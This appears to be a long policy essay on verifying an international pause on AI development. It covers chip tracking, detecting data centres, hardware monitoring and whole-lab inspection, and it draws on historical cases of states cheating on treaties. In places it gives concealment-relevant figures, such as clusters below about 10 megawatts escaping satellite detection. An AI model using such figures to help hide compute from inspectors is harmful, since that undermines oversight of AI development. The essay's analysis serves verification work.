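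Forethought doubts that governments would destroy the data centres if another country broke the agreement. If the United States broke it and China destroyed them, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to about a tenth, because the reserves favour the United States. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robot industries, or the United States could quickly rebuild. China might well prefer to race, and even a few days of hesitation could be too long.

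Capping chip production would address the cause of the problem, because the catch-up time in Gan's model would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing. PauseAI wants a pause to cover relevant hardware improvements as well. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that inspectors could feasibly check that factories were making no specialised AI chips. The site's draft treaty nevertheless allows monitored production to continue so that the world can benefit from the chips.

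Forethought leans towards capping hardware first and letting capability rise slowly through better algorithms. The disadvantages are that algorithms leak and that developers would have less compute to spend on safer methods. But governments could allow more chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy valuable ones. This is a good argument for keeping the stock of chips small until someone has shown that the inspections work.

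If chips keep accumulating, the deadline for discovering cheating has to get shorter. A one-year deadline may suit the start of Gan's pause. At month 12, however, a cheat needs only 8.61 months to catch up, so discovering the cheating after ten months would meet the deadline but be too late. By month 24, the leader would have to detect the cheating and restart within 5.74 months. Meeting this shorter deadline takes more than twice as much monitoring as at the start, and in Gan's example that expense ends the agreement.

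A scheduled restart can make the last months of a pause easier to protect, because a country that starts cheating near the end runs out of time. In Gan's 36-month pause, a secret programme that begins after month 31.8 can't catch up before the leader restarts. But for about 13 months before that, starting at month 18.9, cheating could succeed and would be too hard to deter. A pause of about 26 months would avoid this gap, as would one of about 31 months with matched safety research.

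Cheating late in the pause could still narrow the leader's lead, and a set end date protects against it only if both countries believe the date will hold. A government that expects its rival to agree to an extension can start cheating near the end and count on the extra months. Yet a firm date would force both countries to resume development even if their safety research had fallen behind.

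## What can inspectors see of AI development, and why might states keep them out?

Gan's model reduces monitoring to one number, the rate at which evidence of cheating turns up. Real inspectors would have to find out how many AI chips exist and where they are, which data centres are running, what the chips are computing and what researchers are working on. They can learn a lot about chips and buildings from outside, but little about computations or research without access.

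Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a government that wants to cheat will pick the route where detection is least likely. If inspectors had a 90 percent chance of noticing forbidden training in a known data centre but only a 20 percent chance of finding a secret one, the government would build a secret one. The 20 percent chance is below the 32 percent that deterrence requires in Gan's payoff table, so good inspections at known sites would achieve little.

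### Counting the chips

New AI chips are the easiest thing to track, because almost all of them pass through a few companies. TSMC makes nearly all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging, three firms make the fast memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could build a secret factory for frontier chips today.

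Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips, about 5 percent, unaccounted for. Plan A expects governments to find 98.5 percent, leaving about 300,000 of today's chips missing. Governments can demand sales records that Epoch AI can't, so the higher figure may be right, but even 300,000 chips are enough for several very large clusters.

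A chip's location can also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI had matched only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings, though it was looking only for the largest sites. Many of the chips without a known owner probably belong to ordinary small companies, so an untraced chip isn't necessarily a smuggled one.

Smuggling a chip becomes much riskier once it is in a register. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check the location of random samples of chips throughout their lives. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate the odds for a similar problem, detecting devices that someone has tampered with. If inspectors test one device in 1,000, they have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered devices.

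The same arithmetic applies to missing chips. If a state had diverted 1,000 registered chips to a secret site, there would be a 63 percent chance that inspectors would ask to see at least one of them. If it had diverted 3,000, the chance would be 95 percent. But sampling can't detect chips that were never registered, so chips that disappear before an agreement starts are the bigger worry.

### Finding the data centres

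The largest AI data centers are hard to miss. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene needs enough electricity for the population of Seattle, and building it takes a few thousand workers and about two years. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a public database, tracks sites like this with satellite images and building permits. Other data center listings vary in accuracy and completeness, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends checking them independently against satellite images.

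Smaller sites are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power. Below this size, a data centre's cooling equipment starts to look like that of a hospital or a hotel. Small data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records, since many factories and offices use as much power. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

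Whether small sites matter depends on what an agreement forbids. Most schemes limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The strictest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes superintelligence would probably cause human extinction. Its proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Training DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one sets its ban at 10^25 and two set theirs at 10^27.

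An H100 running at half its peak low-precision speed performs about 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, sites of different sizes would reach the strictest and loosest limits in these times:

| Size of site, in H100s | How visible it is if nobody hides it | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | Usually findable by satellite | 28 hours | 3 years |
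| 1,000 | Hard to tell from other buildings | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | No distinctive outward signs | 4 months | 317 years |

To enforce a ban at 10^27 FLOP, inspectors would mainly need to watch sites that satellites can see, because smaller ones would take decades to exceed the limit. At 10^24, they would have to find a hundred chips in a space the size of a shipping container within four months. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs. That is a good reason for caution, but the low limit makes their agreement much harder to verify. Any limit also has to come down as algorithms improve, so a ban that started at 10^27 would gradually become harder to verify too.

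All of this assumes that no state is trying to hide a site. If one is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think clusters near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

These estimates concern the size of a site, but Gan's model requires the speed of detection. Inspectors might take a month or three years to find a site that is findable. The two years needed to build a very large site from scratch provide some warning, but a smaller site in an existing building, with chips acquired before the agreement, might provide almost none.

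The search gets harder every year as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a site just small enough to escape the satellite test could hold about 2.6 times as much computing power after two years.

### What are the chips doing?

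A known data centre might be serving customers, doing permitted safety research or training a forbidden model, and all three can look the same from outside the building. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to tell them apart.

One method is to have the chips keep records themselves. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which model, and inspectors could check that the certificates account for all of the chip's time. This would give inspectors the clearest view of any method, but current chips probably aren't secure enough. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in similar security features in its own and AMD's products. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so the chips might have to be replaced. Baker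 and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing all 20.2 million frontier chips would cost about $600 billion.

Network taps are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, so inspectors can compare it with what the declared job should produce. They don't rely on the chips' own security, but the strongest versions would need redesigned networking hardware.

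Inspectors could also use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing the chips have done, then check whether the declared jobs add up to that amount. To test a declaration, they would rerun random segments of the training on computers they trust and check that the results roughly match. Data centres could add the sensors to existing chips, but precise accounting might take one sensor per chip, or millions in total. Sensors also have a margin of error, so they are better at ruling out a large secret training run than a small one.

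Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, combine monitoring with enforcement. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant enclosure with a second processor that checks what the chip does and could block it from breaking the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each supply one such processor. The device would lock itself if the two disagreed, so neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor. Aarne and Petrie think countries could scale up a basic version relatively quickly and reach a very high degree of assurance with enough time, but they give no dates.

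### What are the researchers working on?

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms. Such research may need few chips, so inspectors would learn little about it by counting chips and would have to get their evidence from people.

Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage as ways to detect cheating. States could use all of these soon, and Scher and Thiergart rate human sources as highly feasible within a year. It is unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. The published papers on GPT-4 and Google's Gemini list 287 and 1,254 contributors. If each contributor had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 25 percent for the GPT-4 team, 71 percent for the Gemini team and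 2 percent for a secret team of 20. As AI does more AI development, cheating will need fewer people and these methods will become less effective.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a more intrusive method called whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could read, but not change, internal messages, code and records of how the company used its chips, and could question employees about their work. Most AI companies already log their experiments, and many record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so the inspectors would need little new technology.

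This is probably the best available way to check what researchers at a known company are doing. It even makes detailed rules enforceable, such as a limit on how long AI systems may do research without supervision. It doesn't help with unknown laboratories, for which AI Frontiers relies instead on chip records, satellite images and electricity data.

### Comparing the schemes

| Scheme | What it covers | Main evidence | Readiness | Cost |
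|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^22 FLOP, some research, and any cluster of more than 16 H100s | Chip tracking, resident inspectors, intelligence | Technically sufficient today, in the authors' view | Lost AI benefits and the American lead, with no total in dollars |
| Baker and colleagues | Uses of thousands of chips over several months | Three technical and three human sources | Human sources soon, technical ones after more research | $120 billion if 4 million chips need replacing |
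| Aarne and Petrie | Whatever rules the devices contain | Sealed processors and oversight of their production | No date given | Perhaps 5 to 10 percent on top of the chip, as an illustration |
| AI Frontiers | Research and training at known companies | Inspectors and company records | Available now | Little money, but many trade secrets |

Scher and colleagues' claim that their plan is ready today is the hardest to accept. The plan would require every cluster of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) to be in a monitored site. Satellites can't find clusters anywhere near that small, so the plan relies on supply-chain records, informants and surprise inspections. These would have to work far better than any demonstration so far suggests they do.

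Baker and colleagues' scheme needs less from each method because it combines six largely independent ones. If each of the three human sources had an independent 12 percent chance of exposing a violation in time, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 32 percent, which is enough for deterrence in Gan's payoff table. With all six methods, each would need only about a 6 percent chance. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues that perfect verification is impossible, so the aim should be to make cheating detectable and disadvantageous enough that complying is rational.

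The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that detection methods fail independently. A small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and spies at once. Technical methods would add the most because they fail in different ways, but they aren't ready. In 2024, funders granted $4.1 million for research on flexHEGs, less than the price of 150 H100 chips.

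### When inspection endangers the inspected

A state may refuse inspectors even if it is complying with an agreement, because inspections that reveal enough to show compliance may also help a rival defeat it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control.

In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other can inspect it. In each period, arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects the attempt with probability τ, which rises as the first state opens up to inspection. Future payoffs count less by a factor δ per period. The first state will comply if

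δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

S is the surplus a deal creates by avoiding arms spending or war. N is what the state could get in a conflict after arming, and P is what it gets if punished for cheating. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. This condition sets a minimum for τ.

The deal also has to be safe for the inspected state. The more inspectors see, the more the inspecting state could get by starting a conflict, which Coe and Vaynman write as a value W that rises with τ. The deal is possible only if

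1 + δW + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

V is what the inspected state could expect if it shut the inspectors out and then tried and failed to arm. The left side adds up what the two states could get by abandoning the deal, and the right side is the total value of lasting peace. If the left side is larger, no way of dividing the benefits will satisfy both states. This condition sets a maximum for τ.

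For illustration, suppose lasting peace is worth 10 in total and a conflict today is worth 4 to each state. A state that had secretly armed would get 8.5 from a conflict. Arming costs 0.2 and succeeds 30 percent of the time, and δ is 0.9. Assume too that inspections certain to detect arming would shift some of the value of a conflict from the inspected state to its rival, and that weaker inspections would shift proportionally less.

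| Value shifted by perfect inspection | Detection needed | Most detection that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | 48% | 87% | Yes |
| 1.5 | 56% | 58% | Barely |
| 2 | 66% | 44% | No |

As inspections reveal more, the safe maximum falls and the required minimum rises. The minimum rises because a stronger rival demands more, which leaves less to reward the inspected state for complying.

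The first row illustrates Coe and Vaynman's surprising result that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would face the same response as it would without a deal, so both states might as well save the cost of an arms race.

In the main version of the model, the inspecting state gives up no arms of its own. But a country that has paused its own AI development needs time to restart, so it could be worse off than if it had never agreed to the pause, even if it discovered the cheating immediately.

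Coe and Vaynman treat the money spent on inspectors as negligible, while in Gan's model the cost of monitoring can make an agreement impossible. Both could be right if monitoring burdens states mainly by exposing their secrets.

### The historical tests

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq is a clear case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. Inspectors had good reason to visit that office, because it was also responsible for concealing the weapons programmes. But Saddam had reason to keep them out, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his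 resistance as evidence that he had weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them and nobody needed inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required intrusive inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have shown how few military supplies it had.

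The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around this problem during the Cold War. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The treaty that followed in 1987 allowed much narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor checked whether each departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

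The evidence is fairly persuasive because much of it comes from officials' private writings. It is weaker as proof that the trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare, since Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and had to judge how severe the trade-off was in each. States can also exaggerate the trade-off. Soviet leaders, for example, eventually concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence.

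### Model weights, trade secrets and military sites

A very large data centre, like a battleship, is hard to build in secret. Construction takes about two years, and a rival can watch it from space. States could therefore verify a limit on new giant data centres without letting anyone in.

What happens inside is more like the aircraft industry. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. AI chips are an extreme case, because the same chip can switch from serving customers to training a forbidden model without outward change. A pause on capability research therefore needs the kind of inspections that Britain refused.

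Model weights are the most dangerous thing inspections could expose. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that attackers can infer secrets such as encryption keys from a chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions. Inspectors' sensors would measure the same signals, so a device that could verify a pause might also be used for spying unless both sides had examined it thoroughly.

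AI Frontiers argues that inspectors would reveal few trade secrets that rivals can't already get. Some secrets already spread through publications and job changes, and foreign intelligence services can get others by bribing employees or breaking into company systems. A report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* supports part of this, calling security at leading labs "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". But China may not have stolen every secret it could. Chinese models still trail American ones by months, and some of that gap may come from knowledge that hasn't leaked.

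If so, whole-lab inspection would hurt the leader more than the follower. It would also make the two more equal, and in Gan's model equal rivals can't sustain a pause for as long as unequal ones. Better detection might make up for this, but the leader would be right to count it as a drawback.

Military data centres are the hardest case, because they hold other secrets alongside any forbidden training. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran handled a similar problem by requiring close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. Coe and Vaynman think such imperfect monitoring can still be enough. It would be riskier for AI, since a state could do its forbidden training at the exempt sites.

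Even declaring where data centres are carries a military risk. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, and that Iran's state media said one was targeted because it supported American military operations. However, Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Satellites can find most large data centres anyway, so declaring them reveals little.

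### Can inspectors learn only whether a state complies?

One possible solution is to design checks that, like the missile sensor of 1987, answer one question and reveal nothing else. For AI, one version is a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that the inspectors supply and the inspected state guards. The state loads its models and training records onto the cluster, the inspectors' software tests them, and only a result such as "pass" or "fail" comes out.

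Limiting how much information can leave protects model weights much better than ideas, because the weights are so large. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* calculates that a connection of 5 kilobits per second would take over three years to leak a model with 70 billion parameters, and leading models are probably much bigger. At the same speed, a ten-page description of a new training method would leak in about a minute. Restricting the result to a single word would prevent that, but inspectors could then no longer follow up on anything suspicious.

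In one early version of such checks, the UK AI Security Institute piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Those partners weren't trying to deceive each other, but in a check between the United States and China, each side would have to worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the equipment to steal secrets or fake a pass.

Joint development could reduce that suspicion. One precedent is the US–Soviet Joint Verification Experiment, which helped later arms agreements, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). A neutral inspectorate could also help, as long as neither side infiltrated it, as the CIA infiltrated the weapons inspectorate in Iraq.

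Until confidential checks are ready, the safest thing to verify is that a data centre is switched off. Inspectors can confirm this without seeing weights, code or research. A pause that turned off every large training cluster would therefore be much easier to check than one that let some work continue. But it would stop safety research that needs those clusters, and in Gan's simulations that research provides most of the benefit of pausing.

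## What happened under treaties that could not be checked?

States have often accepted restrictions without giving each other the access needed to check them. The record of those agreements shows how governments have cheated, how long they kept it secret and what others did when they found out. It can't be used to estimate how likely a government is to cheat on an AI pause.

### Promises without inspectors

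The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce or transfer biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A member that suspects another of a violation can only ask for an explanation or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and broke it from the start. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) reports that it was beginning a massive expansion of its weapons programme at the time. Much of the work went on at Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that posed as a commercial organisation. *Biohazard*, a memoir by Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, reports that the network had more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan.

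Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they underestimated the programme's size. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's main institutes, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris in October 1989, when the convention was 17 years old. According to the Federation of American Scientists, his account showed that the programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

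The response was mostly private. President Bush and prime ministers Thatcher and Major challenged Mikhail Gorbachev about the violations, according to Pasechnik's obituary in The Guardian (2001). The public didn't learn Pasechnik's name until 1994, according to an account from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and ordered it to end, but the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, quoted in *Soviet biological weapons program*, write that officials did not obey.

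The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 also had no inspectors, and it wasn't a treaty. The Soviet Union said in March 1958 that it was halting its tests, and by early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped. Negotiators in Geneva then tried to agree on a permanent ban but couldn't settle how to check for underground explosions. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface Nuclear Testing Moves Underground* (2023) explains that Soviet leaders opposed inspections partly because they had exaggerated their arsenal and spies might find out.

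France stayed outside the moratorium. It had chosen a date for its first test before the moratorium began, and it exploded the bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. Moscow Radio later claimed that the United States had used the French tests to gather information while its own were suspended, according to *New Russian Test Biggest Yet*, a press report from October 1961. True or not, the claim gave the Soviet Union an excuse for having just resumed its own tests.

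On 31 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it did so the next day. By 6 October it had exploded 18 devices, and at the end of that month it set off one of about fifty megatons. A series on that scale takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists were probably preparing it while their diplomats were still negotiating.

President Kennedy ordered new underground tests within five days of the first Soviet explosion. Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* (2011) points out that he could move quickly because weapons establishments had been pressing for a resumption all along. Britain went along very reluctantly, according to Moore's *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where they could detect explosions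 from a distance, but left underground tests legal.

### Limits with gaps in them

Spies could count battleships, but the interwar naval treaties also limited tonnage, which was much harder to check. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, explains that the 1922 Washington treaty measured a ship by its "standard displacement", meaning its weight with crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel. No ship was ever in that condition, so other countries had to rely largely on the builder's declaration.

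Several navies cheated. Naval Gazing describes the cheating as extensive and considers Japan's Mogami-class cruisers probably the worst case. In 1936 an accident forced the Italian cruiser Gorizia, then about five years old, into a British dock at Gibraltar, where British officers could see that it was overweight. According to the history site Navy General Board, six countries that had accepted limits were designing or building battleships by the mid-1930s, but only Britain, France and the United States felt obliged to comply.

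The treaties also left room for legal competition. Under the Washington treaty, the United States gave up 771,000 tons of large warships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000. They could still build as many submarines and smaller cruisers as they liked, and competition moved to those ships. The treaty did stop a race in the most expensive ships, so Arms Control Wonk (2012), an arms-control blog, goes too far when it calls the ten-year break in battleship building a "fiction" because of this shift. The 1930 London treaty extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

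The London treaty also had an early escalator clause, a rule that let members exceed their limits without leaving the treaty. A member could use it if construction by a country not bound by those limits threatened its security. The Office of the Historian's *Retention of naval tonnage* lists American dispatches from 1936 about using this clause to keep ships that members would otherwise have had to scrap.

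Japan refused to join the next London treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed in March 1936. The treaty limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns, but its escalator clauses let members respond if other countries built larger ones. In 1938 Japan refused to say whether it was building larger ones, and the three members raised their limit to 45,000 tons. The clauses let them respond to Japan's secrecy without proof, but they still underestimated what Japan was building. The Yamato, then under construction, was a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

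Iraq exploited a different kind of gap. As a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), it had promised to declare its nuclear material to the IAEA and not to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors visited the declared facilities at the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. According to Thome (1992), a former IAEA official, those facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site.

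Iraq ran a secret weapons programme from the early 1980s, partly in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that the inspectors were working under a standard agreement that was not designed to find secret facilities. Its negotiators seem to have assumed that intelligence agencies would find them, that most states couldn't build them and that no government would let inspectors go wherever they wanted.

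After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also made an emergency plan to seize uranium that was under inspection and turn it into one or two bombs. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) estimates that this would have taken until at least 1991, and that the longer programme would probably have produced a small arsenal by the mid-1990s. Allied bombing in the Gulf War stopped the emergency plan by destroying equipment it needed, though according to Baker the bombers hit that equipment by accident.

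Only Iraq's defeat in 1991 exposed the programme. Even then, Iraq first declared that it had no forbidden nuclear material, and eight days later admitted only to what the IAEA already knew about. Iraq buried equipment and moved it between sites in convoys. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that Iraqi personnel fired warning shots when inspectors photographed one convoy leaving by a back gate. According to the Washington Institute, the IAEA eventually found nuclear activity at thirty sites, only one of which Iraq had declared before the war.

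The discovery led to the Additional Protocol, which states can add to their existing inspection agreements. It binds only the states that accept it, which must declare more of their nuclear industry and let inspectors visit suspicious sites at short notice.

### Inspectors who worked for the whalers

The 1946 whaling convention set up the International Whaling Commission, which limited catches and protected some species. Each country reported its own catch, and each factory ship carried an inspector from its own country.

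Soviet whalers began breaking the rules on a large scale in 1948. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that the whalers killed 534,119 whales in all and did not report 178,726 of them. They killed 48,721 humpbacks in the Antarctic but reported only 2,710. The humpback populations near Australia and New Zealand collapsed so quickly that both countries had to close their whaling stations.

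*Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) reports that the ministry in charge of whaling set production targets, paid bonuses to crews that met them, and also paid the inspectors. During the voyage, an inspector and an engineer would "clean" the records by deleting protected whales or relisting them as legal species. In a 1967 report, one inspector described his main task as helping to fulfil the state plan and reducing violations. His fleet killed 132 protected right whales that season, and the ministry imposed a fine for one of them.

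The false figures also misled the other members. Soviet fleets killed many small female sperm whales but reported them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal size, which encouraged everyone to kill more females.

Norway proposed independent observers in 1954, but none sailed until 1972. The Soviet Union repeatedly delayed the plan, objecting that observers would be useless while some whaling countries were outside the convention, and later insisting on renegotiating national quotas first. A secret Soviet report from 1961 estimated that 60 percent of the whales killed by its Antarctic fleets had been taken illegally, and that observers would end those catches.

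Other countries had many clues that the Soviet Union was cheating. Biologists fired numbered tags into humpbacks, and Soviet ships returned two of the tags but reported that they came from other species. Norwegian whalers openly discussed Soviet cheating among themselves, but Norway didn't raise it at the commission because it feared the Soviet Union would leave. The convention also had no procedure for reporting another member's violations.

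Large-scale cheating ended when the observers arrived in 1972. Scarcity of whales probably doesn't explain the change, because in the last Antarctic season before then, the Soviet fleets still took more than twice their quota of baleen whales. Some falsification continued on ships with Japanese observers, who came from Japan's whaling industry. Japan was buying Soviet whale meat at the time, so some observers had reason to ignore it.

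The full story emerged only after the Soviet Union collapsed, when Alexey Yablokov, an adviser to President Yeltsin, presented it at a scientific conference in 1993. Much of the proof came from the biologist Dmitry Tormosov, who had secretly kept more than 57,000 catch records that he was supposed to destroy.

### A treaty with real inspections

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and factories, and the two countries destroyed more than 2,600 missiles. The ban was permanent, but the inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and after that each country had to rely on its own intelligence.

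Russia began secretly developing a banned missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s, according to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile over long distances from a fixed launcher on land if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia used this exception to test the 9M729 beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then tested it at shorter ranges from a mobile one. Each type of test could look legal on its own, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

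American agencies noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) traces what followed. The Obama administration began telling members of Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of violating the treaty in 2014. Russia deployed the missile in about December 2016, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

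Russia has always denied the violation. Coats recalls that Russia kept demanding more information to work out how the United States had detected the missile. Russia admitted that the missile existed only after Washington published its Russian name in 2017, and still denied that it could fly beyond the limit. An accuser may have to choose between persuading others and protecting its sources.

Baker tentatively counts this as a success for monitoring, because the United States discovered the missile before it changed the military balance. Five years after the first public accusation, Russia reportedly had fewer than 100 of the missiles. The case's implications for inspections are less clear. The violation began a few years after inspections ended, but inspectors had visited only declared sites and might not have seen a new missile under development.

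### The cases side by side

| Agreement | Means of checking | Violation | How others found out | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention: no biological weapons | No inspections | Soviet Union expanded its programme | A defector | 17 years | Private protests, then an order to stop that officials ignored |
| Test moratorium: no nuclear tests | No inspectors, but others could detect large tests | Soviet Union resumed testing | Soviet announcement | None | United States resumed within weeks, partial treaty in 1963 |
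| Naval treaties: limits on warships | Declarations and spies | Japan, Italy and others understated tonnage | Suspicion, and a visit to a British dock | About 5 years for the Gorizia | Higher limits after Japan left |
| NPT in Iraq: no nuclear weapons | Inspections of declared sites | Secret weapons programme | Defeat in war | About 10 years | Dismantling, and stronger inspections for states that accept them |
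| Whaling convention: catch limits and protected species | Each country's own inspectors | 178,726 unreported Soviet kills | Soviet scientists | 45 years | Observers in 1972, but no penalty |
| INF Treaty: no intermediate-range missiles on land | Inspections until 2001, intelligence throughout | Russia built a banned missile | American intelligence | About 3 years to first suspicions | American withdrawal 11 years later |

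### Weak checks or strong motives?

Not every country cheated when checking was weak. All NPT members without nuclear weapons originally faced the same or similar inspections as Iraq. Baker cites a count of seven that pursued nuclear weapons while they were members, about 4 percent of the membership. But most members had neither the means nor much reason to build a bomb, so the rate was higher among those with both.

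Motives alone don't explain the pattern either. Soviet whalers had the same targets and bonuses in the early 1970s as before, but most of the illegal catch stopped once independent observers came on board. This is the clearest evidence in the six cases that better checking changes behaviour. The 1961 report strengthens it, because Soviet officials expected observers to have this effect.

The test moratorium shows the limits of verification. The Soviet Union could hardly have hidden a fifty-megaton explosion, and it didn't try. It preferred testing to the moratorium even though it knew the United States would respond, so better monitoring would not have changed its decision.

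When compliance was easy to check in one place and hard in another, governments cheated where checking was hard. Iraq built its programme outside the declared facilities, and Baker found no case of a state taking a significant amount of nuclear material from a facility under the standard inspections. Navies obeyed the limits on numbers better than the limits on tonnage. Russia used a testing exception. Good inspections at declared sites are useful because they force a cheating government to build something separate and secret, which takes time and money. But a clean record at those sites is weak evidence about the rest of the country.

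### Who exposed the cheating?

Insiders provided the decisive evidence on the Soviet biological and whaling programmes, but only Pasechnik did so while the violations were going on. Thousands of whalers, scientists and officials knew about the illegal catches, yet the full story stayed secret for 45 years.

This is discouraging for plans to rely on whistleblowers during an AI pause. The Guardian's obituary says that Biopreparat employed several thousand scientists and technicians. If it employed about 3,000 throughout, it had one major defector in roughly 50,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a team as large as the one Google credited for Gemini would have about a 2 percent chance of producing a whistleblower in a given year. The chance was 71 percent in the earlier illustration, which gave each person a 1 in 1,000 chance.

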